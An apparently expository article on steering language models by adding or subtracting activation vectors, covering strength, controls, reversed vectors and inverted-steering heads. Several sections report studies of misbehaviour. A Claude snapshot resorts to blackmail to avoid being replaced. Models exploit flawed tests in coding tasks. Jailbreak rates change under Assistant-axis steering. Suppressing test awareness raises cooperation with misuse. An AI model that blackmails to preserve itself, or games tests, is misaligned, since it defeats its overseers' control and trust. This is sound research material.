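Suppose "nice" has an M of 1 and a probability of 5%, "ecstatic" has an M of 2 and a probability of 0.1%, and all other tokens have an M of 0. At a strength of 3, "nice" rises to 43% and "ecstatic" to 17%. At a strength of 6, "nice" falls to 11% and "ecstatic" rises to 89%. A token's probability grows as long as its M is above the average under the current probabilities, but increasing the strength raises that average. Most tokens related to the concept therefore become more likely and then less likely, until a few of them dominate.

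The damage to the model's general predictions starts slowly. For small strengths, the rise in cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is

½α² × (average variance of M)

so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. The proof assumes that the model already fits its training data perfectly, in which case any change must make it worse. On a million tokens of web text, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve around zero in all the models they tested. A judge model's ratings of how often the concept appeared mostly followed an S-curve. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the likeliest next token and the text degenerated.

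At extreme strengths, the prompt no longer matters, and the output scores approach the logit lens scores for the vector alone, apart from normalisation. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for a sycophancy vector included "superior", "brilliant" and "admiring". Such words only repeat what the logit lens already showed, and are not evidence of how the model uses the vector when it answers a question.

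The steering strength at which output collapses varies with the model, vector and prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding that point for each case, then choosing the lower strength that best brings out the concept while keeping the loss within a fixed limit. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that cross-entropy on Qwen3.6-27B kept rising with the strength of uniform steering, consistent with a judge's lower coherence ratings.

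### Angle and length

Adding a vector usually changes the activation's direction and length. If the vector is half as long as the activation and at a right angle to it, the activation turns by 27 degrees and becomes 12% longer.

An activation's angle probably matters more than its length. Activations are rescaled before each layer, so doubling the length changes almost nothing in what the next layer receives. Length does have a delayed effect, because what later layers add turns a longer activation less. A steered activation that is also longer may therefore keep its new direction through more layers.

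The proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues supports this for the case where the strength grows without limit. Normalisation then removes the growing length and leaves only the direction of the vector, and the measured cross-entropy levels off as predicted. At ordinary strengths, adding the vector changes both the direction and the length of the activation. Separating the two effects would require comparing plain addition with a version that turns the activation by the same angle but restores its original length.

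### Controls

Any large enough change to a model's activations might alter its output, so a concept vector's effect needs to be compared with a control. The simplest control is a random vector of equal length. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steers models with a vector for positive versus negative passages. It scales the steering strength to the length of each model's activations and uses a set of random directions at right angles to one another as controls.

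*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) adds a check for selectivity. It measures how a vector extracted from images changes the log-probability of its own emotion and of five others. A vector that raised all six equally would have a larger effect than random vectors, but labelling it with one emotion would not be justified. The emotion vectors favoured the intended emotion over the others. Random vectors of the same length and vectors at a right angle to the emotion vectors did not, and their average effects were at most 0.31, a factor of about 1.4 in probability.

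Random vectors are a weak control, because the model may barely respond to directions in which the activations of real texts hardly vary. Researchers can make a stronger control by shuffling the labels of the contrast set and recomputing the vector with the same estimator. The shuffled vector still reflects differences among the same texts, but the concept cancels out on average. It is usually much shorter than the original, so researchers need to rescale it to the same length. They also need several shuffles, because any single shuffle leaves slightly more of the concept in one group by chance.

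Adding vectors for unrelated concepts tests whether an effect is specific to the concept being studied. If vectors for bread and for calm both make a model less likely to cheat, the calm vector's effect may come from distraction. The best comparison vectors come from the same kind of contrast sets, so that they share artefacts such as the style of the stories used to extract them.

Researchers should also compare steering with a plain prompt, such as an instruction to stay calm, since prompting outperformed every vector in AxBench. If the instruction works as well, there is less reason to use the vector as a tool, although it may still help to explain the behaviour. Measuring how far the prompt moves the projection on the calm vector also gives a useful scale for steering strength, because the model reaches that level without intervention.

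The person or model scoring the outputs should not know which vector or strength produced them. Outputs can contain other clues, such as their length. In the Qwen3.6-27B experiments, unsteered compassionate answers averaged several hundred tokens and steered ones were far shorter, so the researchers compared internal measurements over only the first 50 tokens. A blind judge who prefers long answers would still score the steered answers lower.

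Stricter evaluation has weakened some claims about steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews work in which difference-in-means steering was less effective than earlier reports suggested. It also cites Tan and colleagues, who found that spurious biases accounted for a substantial part of steering's effect on individual inputs.

### Why addition also moves unrelated tokens

Even a vector that passes these controls can change the probability of tokens unrelated to its concept. One reason is that measuring a concept and intervening on it require different vectors, as Park, Choe and Veitch worked out in 2024. A probe's weights are a measuring vector, while the average difference between activations for "He is the" and "She is the" is an intervening vector. Adding a probe's weights to an activation uses a measuring vector to intervene, which *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park,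 Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls a type mismatch.

To see what goes wrong, suppose we add a gender vector at the last layer of a model that completes "He is my" with "father", "mother" or "friend". Each unit of strength lowers the score of "father" by 1, raises the score of "mother" by 1 and leaves the score of "friend" unchanged.

| Strength | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 39% |
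| 1 | 35% | 4% | 61% |
| 3 | 5% | 32% | 63% |
| 5 | 0% | 79% | 21% |

The table shows that a word's probability can change even when its score doesn't. "Friend" keeps the same score throughout, but its probability rises a lot and then falls. Probabilities have to sum to 1, and at first "father" loses more than "mother" can gain from its low start, so "friend" gains too. Park, Choe and Veitch had looked for vectors that change the score difference between "king" and "queen" without changing the one between "king" and "King".

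Park and colleagues observed this leakage in Gemma-3-4B. They steered the model towards third-person verbs as it predicted the next word of "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ideally, probability would have moved from "maintain" to "maintains" and from "operate" to "operates". At intermediate strengths, plain addition moved much of that probability to the word "to" instead. In an image model, steering from cat to dog brought up a picture containing both animals.

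Their alternative, dual steering, leaves the activation aside at first and works with the average of the output matrix's rows, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Let the rows be (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend". The weighted average is

0.60 × (−1, 0) + 0.01 × (1, 0) + 0.39 × (0, 1) = (−0.59, 0.39)

The second number in this average is the probability of "friend". Adding a multiple of the gender vector (1, 0) changes only the first number, so "friend" stays at 39%. At (0.59, 0.39), "mother" has a probability of 60% and "father" 1%.

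The model needs an activation that produces these probabilities, and dual steering finds it in small steps. Each step Δh solves

C Δh = εβ

where β is the probe's vector, ε a small number and C the covariance of the output rows under the current probabilities. C changes along the way, so the path through activation space is curved. Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with the same reading on the probe, this method finds the one whose output probabilities diverge least from the original ones. To conclude that everything unrelated to the concept also changes as little as possible, they need stronger assumptions, including a probe whose reading fully determines the concept's probability.

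In their experiments, plain addition and dual steering both reached the target concept, but dual steering disturbed the other tokens or images less. Plain addition sometimes did nearly as well, often with a difference-in-means vector and when pairs such as "father" and "mother" kept about the same total probability. Even then, it could change the ranking of unrelated tokens. A difference-in-means vector already represents a move from one set of activations to another, which may be part of why it steered better than the probe in AxBench.

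These results all concern the last layer, but most researchers steer at middle layers. Park and colleagues do not establish how the geometry of the last layer carries over to earlier ones.

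## Reversing the vector

Steering with a negative strength subtracts a vector from the activations instead of adding it. Developers do this to suppress unwanted behaviour, such as sycophancy. Researchers also do it to check the results of adding the vector. At small strengths, adding and subtracting a vector do about the same general damage to the model, so damage alone is unlikely to explain why a behaviour increases when the vector is added and decreases when it is subtracted.

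Subtracting a vector can also reveal control that adding it misses. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) added vectors for 53 traits to two open models, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The vectors for nine traits of AI agents, such as "resourceful" and "goal-oriented", raised the scores by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits already scored at least 70 without steering, so the vectors may not control these traits, or the scores may have had little room to rise. Zeng and colleagues used only positive strengths, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Subtraction could help because, when a probability is near 100%, lowering its log-odds changes it much more than raising them by the same amount. For example, a shift of 2 takes a probability of 98% up to 99.7% or down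 to 87%.

Subtracting a calm vector may leave the text neutral, make it express an opposite such as panic, or change it in some other way, for example by making it boastful or incoherent. A judge who rates only calmness could give all three results similarly low scores.

### What the reversed vector contains

Reversing a difference-in-means vector swaps the two groups of texts:

−(m₊ − m₋) = m₋ − m₊

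Reversing the vector gives a plus sign to anything that only the baseline texts contained. Turner and colleagues' love vector was love minus hate, so its reverse is hate minus love. Because they chose hate as the baseline, getting hateful text by subtracting the love vector doesn't show that the model represents hate as negative love.

When the baseline is neutral text, the pain vector is pain + unpleasantness, and its reverse is −pain − unpleasantness. No texts about pleasure or relief were used to compute the vector. If subtracting it makes a model cheerful, the cheerfulness cannot have come from the baseline, so we learn something about the model.

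When the baseline is the average of many emotions, the reverse of calm is the average emotion minus calm. There is a more revealing way to write this. Each vector is one emotion's average minus the average of them all, so the vectors sum to zero:

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = 0

Moving the calm vector to the other side gives

−v_calm = the sum of the vectors for all the other emotions

With 171 emotions, subtracting the "calm" vector is the same as adding the other 170 vectors, provided nobody has rescaled them. If the list contained only calm and panic, the reversed calm vector would be the panic vector. If it also contained joy, the reversed vector would be the sum of the panic and joy vectors.

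*Gemotions*, a replication of the emotion study on Google's Gemma 4 31B, illustrates what such a list contains. Its 171 emotions fell into clusters that included 35 joyful ones, 28 fearful, 21 angry, 17 sad and 7 calm. In the sum, joy and sadness should partly cancel, leaving whatever most of the other emotions share and calm lacks. That might be intensity more than panic.

In the replication, the most opposed pair of emotions was "disturbed" and "smug", with a cosine similarity of −0.80. The reversed "disturbed" vector therefore has a similarity of 0.80 to "smug", and it is closer to "self-confident" and "proud" than to "calm". Near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" had a similarity of 0.97, and no reversed emotion vector was nearly that close to another emotion on the list.

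### Where the activation ends up

The effect of a reversed vector depends on what the vector contains, where the activation starts, and what kind of ordinary text produces activations near where it ends up.

Suppose the average projection on the direction for calm is 2 for neutral text and 5 for calm text. Subtracting 3 lowers the average for calm text to 2, the usual value for neutral text, but also lowers the average for neutral text to −1.

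If panicked text is also at −1 and otherwise resembles neutral text, later layers receive what they would receive for panicked text, so the output may read as panic. In this case the model has a single scale from panic through neutral to calm, and the vector moves activations along it.

Panic may instead differ from neutral text along another axis. Suppose the first coordinate is the projection on calm and the second is the amount of panic, with neutral text at (2, 0), calm text at (5, 0) and panicked text at (2, 4). Subtracting 3 from the first coordinate moves neutral text to (−1, 0), which increases its distance from panicked text from 4 units to 5. No ordinary text lies at (−1, 0), so the later layers were not specifically trained to treat it as panic or as anything else.

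Checking only the projection can miss this problem. If the activation for panicked text is at (−1, 4), its projection on calm is −1, the same as that of the steered neutral text, but the two activations are 4 units apart.

Ablation sets every text to the same projection, whereas subtraction moves every text by the same amount. With the single scale from the first case, the projections are:

| Text | Original | After subtracting 3 | After ablation to zero | After ablation to the neutral average |
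|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Panicked | −1 | −4 | 0 | 2 |

For calm text, subtraction and ablation to the neutral average give the same result. For panicked text, subtraction lowers the projection onto the calm vector, while ablation raises it. Neutral text is the most useful test. If subtraction makes a neutral prompt produce panic and ablation to the neutral average does not, then removing calm was not enough to cause the panic, which came from pushing the activation past neutral.

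### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Two vectors from 2023 each worked when applied with one sign but not the other. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through a maze. The network, which isn't a transformer, processes a picture of the whole maze at each step and chooses a move. Langosco and colleagues had trained it on mazes with a piece of cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. In mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

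For each maze, the researchers computed a cheese vector from two pictures:

cheese vector = activation with the cheese − activation without the cheese

The mouse was at its starting square both with and without the cheese. The activation, taken about halfway through the network, contained 32,768 numbers. The team's earlier post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, illustrates the calculation with two numbers. If the activation is (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the vector is the difference, (1, 1). Subtracting it at the starting square gives (0, 2), the activation without cheese, by definition, so that result would prove nothing. But the researchers subtracted the same vector at every square. At the other squares the ordinary activations differ, so the algebra no longer guarantees the result.

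They then measured the probability, across 100 mazes, that the mouse would step towards the cheese at the square where the two routes separate. Subtracting the vector reduced this probability substantially, while adding it made no difference. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size to the activations. This made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so ignoring the cheese isn't just a result of disturbing the network.

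The post suggests that subtracting the vector stops the network from registering cheese at a particular location, rather than removing a desire for cheese. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another where the cheese is in the same place. It did, and it still tended to work when the cheese was up to about two squares from that place. When the cheese was farther away, the vector usually did nothing.

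If subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the mouse, it should also have the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The mouse behaved identically under both conditions in some mazes but differently in others. Mini and colleagues therefore treat this explanation as an important approximation, but not a complete account.

It could also explain why adding the vector did nothing. The network already registers the cheese, so a second signal for the same cheese adds no information. The limit would have to be in what the network registers and not in the mouse's behaviour, because the mouse still ignored the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it had a choice.

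Another experiment supports this. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that track the cheese's location. Setting a single number in one of them to a high value often drew the mouse to the corresponding spot, even though it held no cheese. An extra cheese signal can therefore attract the mouse when it points to a new place. However, Turner, who supervised the project, found that adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze for a similar network trained with a six-by-six cheese area. The hiding explanation doesn't predict this result, though one maze is little evidence.

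The top-right vector showed the opposite pattern. Turner edited a maze so that a path led to its top-right corner, then subtracted the original maze's activation from the edited maze's. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner. Subtracting it had little effect, and he wrote that he did not know why.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for reaching the corner and that the vector raises it. A commenter on Turner's post suggested that the vector changes the network's perception of the maze, making it respond as if there were a path to the corner. The commenter doesn't discuss subtraction, but by this explanation, if the maze has no such path, subtracting the vector removes a signal that wasn't there.

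If perception is the right explanation, both asymmetries have the same cause. Adding the cheese vector changed little because the mazes already contained cheese, as did subtracting the top-right vector because they already lacked a path to the corner. One could test this by adding the cheese vector in mazes without cheese and subtracting the top-right vector in mazes with a path to the corner. Both should have a larger effect there.

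Anyone who tries this should check the sign first. The formula for the top-right vector in the paper's main text subtracts the edited maze from the original, but the paper's appendix and Turner's post subtract in the opposite order.

### Blackmail and cheating in Claude

In the maze, reversing the cheese vector mostly made the concept disappear. Reversing "calm" in Claude seems to do more than that.

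Sofroniew and colleagues steered an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where it plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. From the emails, Alex learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does this.

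Adding the "desperate" vector increased blackmail and adding "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The capitals look more like the opposite of calm than its absence, but the reversed vector contains 170 other emotions, and any strong one might have a similar effect.

Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale from nervous to calm. If "nervous" were the negative of "calm", subtracting it would have the same effect as adding "calm", which reduced blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that subtracting "nervous" removed the model's hesitation. If so, agitation and a lack of hesitation could each make blackmail more likely, with the "calm" vector affecting agitation and the "nervous" vector affecting hesitation.

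A lower blackmail rate also does not necessarily mean better behavior. Adding a moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair. This did not count as blackmail because the model had given up its leverage.

The researchers found a similar difference between rate and manner in programming tasks where the model could pass the tests only by exploiting a flaw in them. For example, it could use a shortcut that worked for the tested numbers but not in general. Adding "desperate" and subtracting "calm" increased this kind of cheating by about the same amount, while adding "calm" reduced it.

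The model wrote different text while cheating, depending on which vector was changed. With "calm" subtracted, it wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and celebrated when the tests passed. With "desperate" added, it cheated just as much, but its reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Someone who measured only the cheating rate might have concluded that subtracting "calm" was the same as adding "desperate".

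The contents of the vectors may explain this. Reversing "calm" directly promotes the swear words at the bottom of the calm vector's token list, and the reversed vector includes excitement and joy as well as fear and anger. A model that is less calm might therefore celebrate, which would be odd if it were panicking. The "desperate" vector is more specific, and might change what the model is willing to do without changing its tone as much. Adding a separately extracted "excited" vector would help test this. If it also produced outbursts but no extra cheating, the tone and the cheating would have different causes.

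### The replication on Gemma

*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail experiment with 100 trials per condition. It used vectors from layer 40 of Gemma's 60, at a strength of 0.05.

| Condition | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Calm subtracted | 91% |
| Desperate added | 89% |
| No steering | 86% |
| Calm added | 82% |

All three steered rates moved in the expected direction, and the project concludes that the vectors have a causal influence. The evidence for this is not very strong. Subtracting "calm" raised the rate by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 14. Even the 9-point difference between subtracting and adding "calm" has an interval that just includes zero. If steering had no effect, the rate would still be below the baseline with "calm" added and above it in the other two conditions about one time in twelve.

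The high baseline makes the effect look smaller than it may be. An increase from 86% to 91% is a shift of 0.5 in log-odds. The same shift would raise Claude's baseline of 22% to about 32%, which would be easier to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 86% and 91% would require about 630 trials per condition.

The project reports no comparison with random vectors, so more trials alone would not show whether the "calm" vector was responsible. The result is consistent with the one from Claude, but it adds little evidence that reversing "calm" causes blackmail.

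### Subtracting a trait after training

Researchers usually subtract a persona vector to remove a trait rather than to produce its opposite. For Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on datasets that made the models more evil, more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts. One dataset consisted of wrong answers to maths problems. Subtracting the matching persona vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait, but it could also lower the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

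The calm example suggests one reason. If an evil answer projects at 5 and an ordinary one at 2, subtracting 3 returns the evil answer to normal. But an ordinary answer about chemistry starts at 2, so the same subtraction takes it to −1. The model then works from an activation that may never have occurred in training. Anthropic did not test this explanation, and the damage might also come from other features in the vector.

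The researchers had more success adding the evil vector during fine-tuning than subtracting it afterwards. They then ran the model without it. Because the vector already produced the evil behavior needed to fit the training data, fine-tuning changed the model's weights less in that direction. This kept the trait low with little or no loss on MMLU.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares two ways of reducing sycophancy in a Gemma and a Qwen model. One subtracts a sycophancy vector from the model's activations, and the other adds vectors for critical roles. Each role vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its default assistant, so it isn't extracted specifically to target sycophancy. According to the paper's subtitle, these off-the-shelf vectors "rival" targeted steering.

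If two such different vectors reduce sycophancy, a lower sycophancy score after subtraction doesn't show whether the model has stopped flattering people or taken on a critical character. Reading its answers to users who are right should help distinguish the two, since a model that is only less sycophantic would still agree with them.

The paper also compares each vector with ten random ones at the same strength and reports the mean and standard deviation for the random ones. For the sycophancy vector, the strength is −2,000 in Gemma and −200 in Qwen.

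### Away from the Assistant

Reversing a concept vector can also produce something that is neither the absence of the concept nor a clear opposite. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues built a vector by taking a model's average activation in its default Assistant character and subtracting its average over many roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. The reversed vector is the average role minus the Assistant. Its effect on a model is hard to predict, because the average of such different roles doesn't correspond to any particular character.

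The researchers told three models to play 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger or lawyer, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually took on the role but still identified themselves as AI. A judge model sorted the steered answers by whether the model spoke as the Assistant or as a human, nonhuman or mystical character.

Moderate subtraction made all three models more likely to take on another identity, but the kind of identity varied by model. Qwen 3 32B tended to take on human identities. Its economist was born in São Paulo, and its debugger was named Alex Carter. Gemma 2 27B usually took on nonhuman identities, and Llama 3.3 70B split about evenly between the two. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose. Qwen also produced some, including a passage about a coder named C-17 who prays to the god of the code.

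The mystical style probably comes from the roles averaged to make the vector, though it could simply be what a badly disturbed model writes. Many of these roles, such as analyst and reviewer, resemble the Assistant and largely cancel when the researchers subtract it. The roles furthest from the Assistant, such as bard, prophet and ghost, contribute most of what is left.

A test on two base models, which had no training as assistants, supports this. The researchers added the Assistant vector while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to", and mentions of a spiritual or religious purpose decreased significantly. It therefore isn't surprising that subtracting the vector increases spiritual content. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show whether disturbing the activations also contributes.

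The researchers tested the vector on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model, using ones that assign the model a harmful character. Adding the vector significantly reduced harmful answers, while subtracting it increased them only slightly. The jailbreaks already succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without the vector, which left less room for an increase, and the quality of the answers also fell at high strengths.

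For practical use, the researchers replaced constant steering with activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection is outside a set limit. With a unit vector u and a lower limit τ, it computes

h′ = h − min(u·h − τ, 0)u

If τ is 2, an activation of −1 rises to 2 and an activation of 5 stays the same. Replacing min with max sets an upper limit instead, which would suit an unwanted trait. This would lower the evil answer's activation from 5 to 2 and leave the chemistry question's unchanged.

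Setting a lower limit on activations along the Assistant vector at several layers reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without reducing performance across four capability tests. The researchers used the same tests to choose the layers and the limit, so the figure may be somewhat too high. The result still suggests that much of the capability loss from steering comes from changing activations that didn't need changing.

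### Suppressing evaluation awareness

The choice between subtraction and ablation also matters for safety audits. When Anthropic inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's representations of being tested, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse.

Suppose the vector for evaluation awareness is the average activation on texts that look like tests minus the average on texts that look like real use. Subtracting this vector then adds whatever distinguishes real use. Subtracting a little may bring a test prompt's projection onto the vector to the usual value for a real conversation, which is what the auditors want. Subtracting more takes it past that value, and the model may then treat the situation as more certainly real than any actual conversation. Ablation that sets the projection to its average over real conversations would avoid this.

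Even if the projection matches, subtracting the vector may have changed more than evaluation awareness. Test prompts often contain suspicious requests, so the vector may also partly represent suspicion of the user, and subtracting it could make the model more trusting. Auditors can check for this by subtracting the vector during conversations that the model already treats as real. If the model also cooperates more with misuse in those conversations, the loss of evaluation awareness can't fully explain the increase. Auditors would also need to run the same audit with random vectors.

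### A procedure for reversing a vector

The following procedure uses calm as the example, but it works for any concept with a plausible opposite.

1. Choose prompts for which the behaviour is neither rare nor nearly certain without steering, so that it can move both ways. Include some prompts that normally produce calm answers and some that produce neutral ones.

2. Project calm, neutral and panicked texts onto the vector. This shows how far each strength will move an activation and whether any ordinary text has the resulting projection.

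3. Steer at equally spaced positive and negative strengths until the output degrades on each side. Record coherence as well as calmness. The sweep may show that the vector works backwards, with subtraction making the text calmer.

4. Mix the outputs from all conditions and hide the strengths from the judges. Ask for a free description before offering any categories, because a judge who has to choose between "calm" and "panicked" cannot report that the model has become boastful. Score the tone separately from the behaviour.

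5. Extract a panic vector from its own texts, with neutral text as the baseline, and add it at the same length. Its cosine similarity with the reversed calm vector is useful, but the outputs matter more.

6. Ablate the calm direction to its neutral average on the same prompts.

7. Repeat the steering with random vectors of the same length. If the calm vector is no different from the others, it still has a 1 in 11 chance of producing a larger effect than all of ten random vectors. With nineteen, the chance is 1 in 20.

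The combination of results then narrows down what the subtraction did:

| Subtracting calm | Ablating to the neutral average | Adding the separate panic vector | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm answers become neutral | Same effect | Answers become panicked | The concept disappeared |
| Neutral answers become panicked | Little effect | Same kind of panic | The opposite appeared |
| Neutral answers change in another way | Little effect | A different change | The vector contains something else, or the activation left its ordinary range |
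| No larger effect than random vectors | Little effect | Any | General disturbance |

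## Vectors that detect a concept but steer against it

A sweep over positive and negative strengths can also show that subtracting a vector brings out the concept and adding it suppresses the concept, even though the vector detects it very well. This result isn't in the table. Torop and colleagues found such vectors in three language models and call them inverted-steering vectors.

One such vector was for corrigibility in Qwen 2.5 14B. In the dataset used, corrigibility means agreeing to become less helpful, harmless or honest. When asked whether it would agree to poke fun at people who ask basic arithmetic questions, the model declined. With the corrigibility vector subtracted, it agreed and offered a sample reply that began "Oh wow, I didn't realize addition was so complex!"

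The estimator isn't to blame, because Torop and colleagues used difference-in-means, which doesn't leave the sign open as principal components do.

### The three conditions

The researchers steered attention heads instead of the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head produces its own short vector, which the model converts and adds to the residual stream. A concept therefore has a separate vector in each head.

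An inverted-steering vector has to meet three conditions, and the last two apply only to strengths at which the model still gives usable answers:

1. It separates texts with the concept from texts without it, with an AUC above a chosen threshold.
2. Its effect is large and inverted.
3. The concept score falls steadily as the strength rises.

If s(α) is the average concept score at strength α, the size of the inverted effect is

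(highest s(α) for α ≤ 0) − (lowest s(α) for α ≥ 0)

Suppose a model shows the concept in 80%, 70%, 50%, 40% and 30% of its answers at steering strengths of −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. The inverted effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. For the third condition, Torop and colleagues use the rank correlation between strength and score, which is −1 here because the score falls each time the strength increases.

The effect size alone is not enough, because both ranges include a strength of zero. The inverted effect can therefore never be negative, and random variation in the scores usually makes it positive. The rank correlation excludes vectors whose scores vary without a consistent trend as the strength changes.

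### The search for inverted vectors

Torop and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards), refusal and truthfulness. The multiple-choice tests measured the model's preference between two lettered answers, only one of which showed the concept. In the open-ended tests, GPT-4.1 mini scored the model's written answers.

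For the multiple-choice search, they separately steered every head with an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness) at 42 strengths between −200 and 200. They discarded strengths that produced more invalid answers or made the model choose the same letter more than 80% of the time. They kept the three inverted vectors and the three regular ones with the largest effects for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, then retested these 90 vectors on new questions.

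One of the clearest cases was a wealth-seeking vector in Qwen. It detected wealth-seeking very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but its inverted effect was 0.5 and its rank correlation was −1, meaning that every increase in strength made the model less inclined to seek wealth.

The search shows that inverted vectors exist for all 15 combinations, but not how common they are, because the researchers kept exactly three from each. There is less evidence for individual vectors in the open-ended tests, where scoring takes more resources. For these tests, the researchers screened the heads with a less demanding measure, steered the six most promising in each combination they examined, and presented four examples.

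### The representation response

The cheaper measure uses the fact that many heads in a model detect the same concept. If adding a wealth vector to one head makes later heads register less wealth, the answer will probably contain less of it too. The calculation has five steps:

1. Add α times the vector to the head under test while the model reads a question, before it writes any answer.
2. At the last token, measure how much this changes the projection of a later head's output onto that head's own vector for the concept. Average the change over many questions.
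3. Divide the average change by the standard deviation of the same projection across questions without steering.
4. Repeat at several strengths and fit a straight line to the results. Its slope is the representation response.
5. Average the slopes over all later heads that detect the concept well.

If κ(α) is the result of the third step, the slope is

Γ = cov(α, κ(α)) / var(α)

For example, suppose a later head's projections have a standard deviation of 4, and steering strengths of −10, 0 and 10 change their average by 2, 0 and −2. Dividing by 4 gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the slope is −0.05. If two other heads have slopes of −0.03 and 0.02, the average slope is −0.02. A negative average predicts that the vector is inverted.

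On the 90 vectors, this average separated inverted from regular ones with an AUC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 81% correctly. For the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects, the AUC rose to 0.99. Testing one steering strength for corrigibility in Gemma took 3 seconds with this measure, whereas generating open-ended answers took almost 3 minutes, and a judge would still have to score them.

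The accuracy is probably lower for an ordinary head, because the researchers chose the 90 vectors for their large effects and the measure worked less well on the weaker ones. The measure also cannot work for a head with no good detectors of the concept after it.

Torop and colleagues call the representation response a diagnostic rather than an explanation. It shows that an inverted vector makes later heads respond as if the concept were absent, but not why.

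One possibility, which they did not test, is that some heads respond to a concept by weakening its effect on the answer. Suppose that when a text is about wealth, the rest of the model contributes 3 to a wealth-seeking answer and one head contributes −1. The total is 2, so the model still favours the wealth-seeking answer. If the head is active only for texts about wealth, its activity reliably identifies them, but doubling its output lowers the total to 1.

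### Flipping the inverted heads

Inverted vectors weaken inference-time intervention, a method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method steers the heads that best detect a concept, all with the same sign. If ten heads each have an effect of size 1 but three are inverted, the total effect is 7 − 3 = 4. Flipping the sign for those three would raise it to 10.

Torop and colleagues flipped every head with a negative average response and compared the results with the original method. They used open-ended questions to test both promoting and suppressing each concept, for a total of 30 experiments. Flipping improved the results in 27 of them, by between 0.9% and 138%, including all 20 on Gemma and Olmo and 7 of the 10 on Qwen. The researchers have no explanation for the other three.

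The results for truthfulness in Gemma show what the wrong signs can do:

| Gemma 3 12B | Average truthfulness score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.71 |
| Promoting truthfulness, original signs | 0.71 |
| Promoting truthfulness, corrected signs | 0.82 |
| Suppressing truthfulness, original signs | 0.75 |
| Suppressing truthfulness, corrected signs | 0.65 |

With the original signs, promoting truthfulness had no effect and suppressing it seemed to make the model slightly more truthful. The test had 412 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.02. The rise from 0.71 to 0.75 may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.71 and 0.82 probably isn't.

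The strengths that worked best also suggest that some heads had been counteracting others. The researchers chose the number of heads and the strength on separate validation questions. In 6 of the 30 experiments with the original signs, the best strength was 0.25, the weakest available. With corrected signs, it was never below 0.5. A comparison with random flips of the same number of heads would strengthen this evidence.

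These results apply to constant vectors added to attention heads in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most experiments in earlier sections steered the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many heads. It is unclear how often vectors in the residual stream are inverted.

### Inputs that respond in reverse

An inverted vector has the wrong effect on average. Earlier work found that even a vector with the right average effect can push some inputs the wrong way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this on 40 multiple-choice datasets with two older chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they measured the difference between the model's scores for the two answers at seven steering strengths and fitted a line. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which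 means that adding the vector made the intended answer less likely.

Reversing the vector does not solve this. If 40% of inputs respond in reverse, flipping the sign fixes those and breaks the other 60%.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the answer letters. Suppose each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the score difference because of the concept, and also favours the letter A by 1.5. The slope is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 when A is the intended answer and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 when it is B. If each letter is the intended answer half the time, the average slope is 0.5 and the vector appears to work, even though it lowers the score difference on half of the questions.

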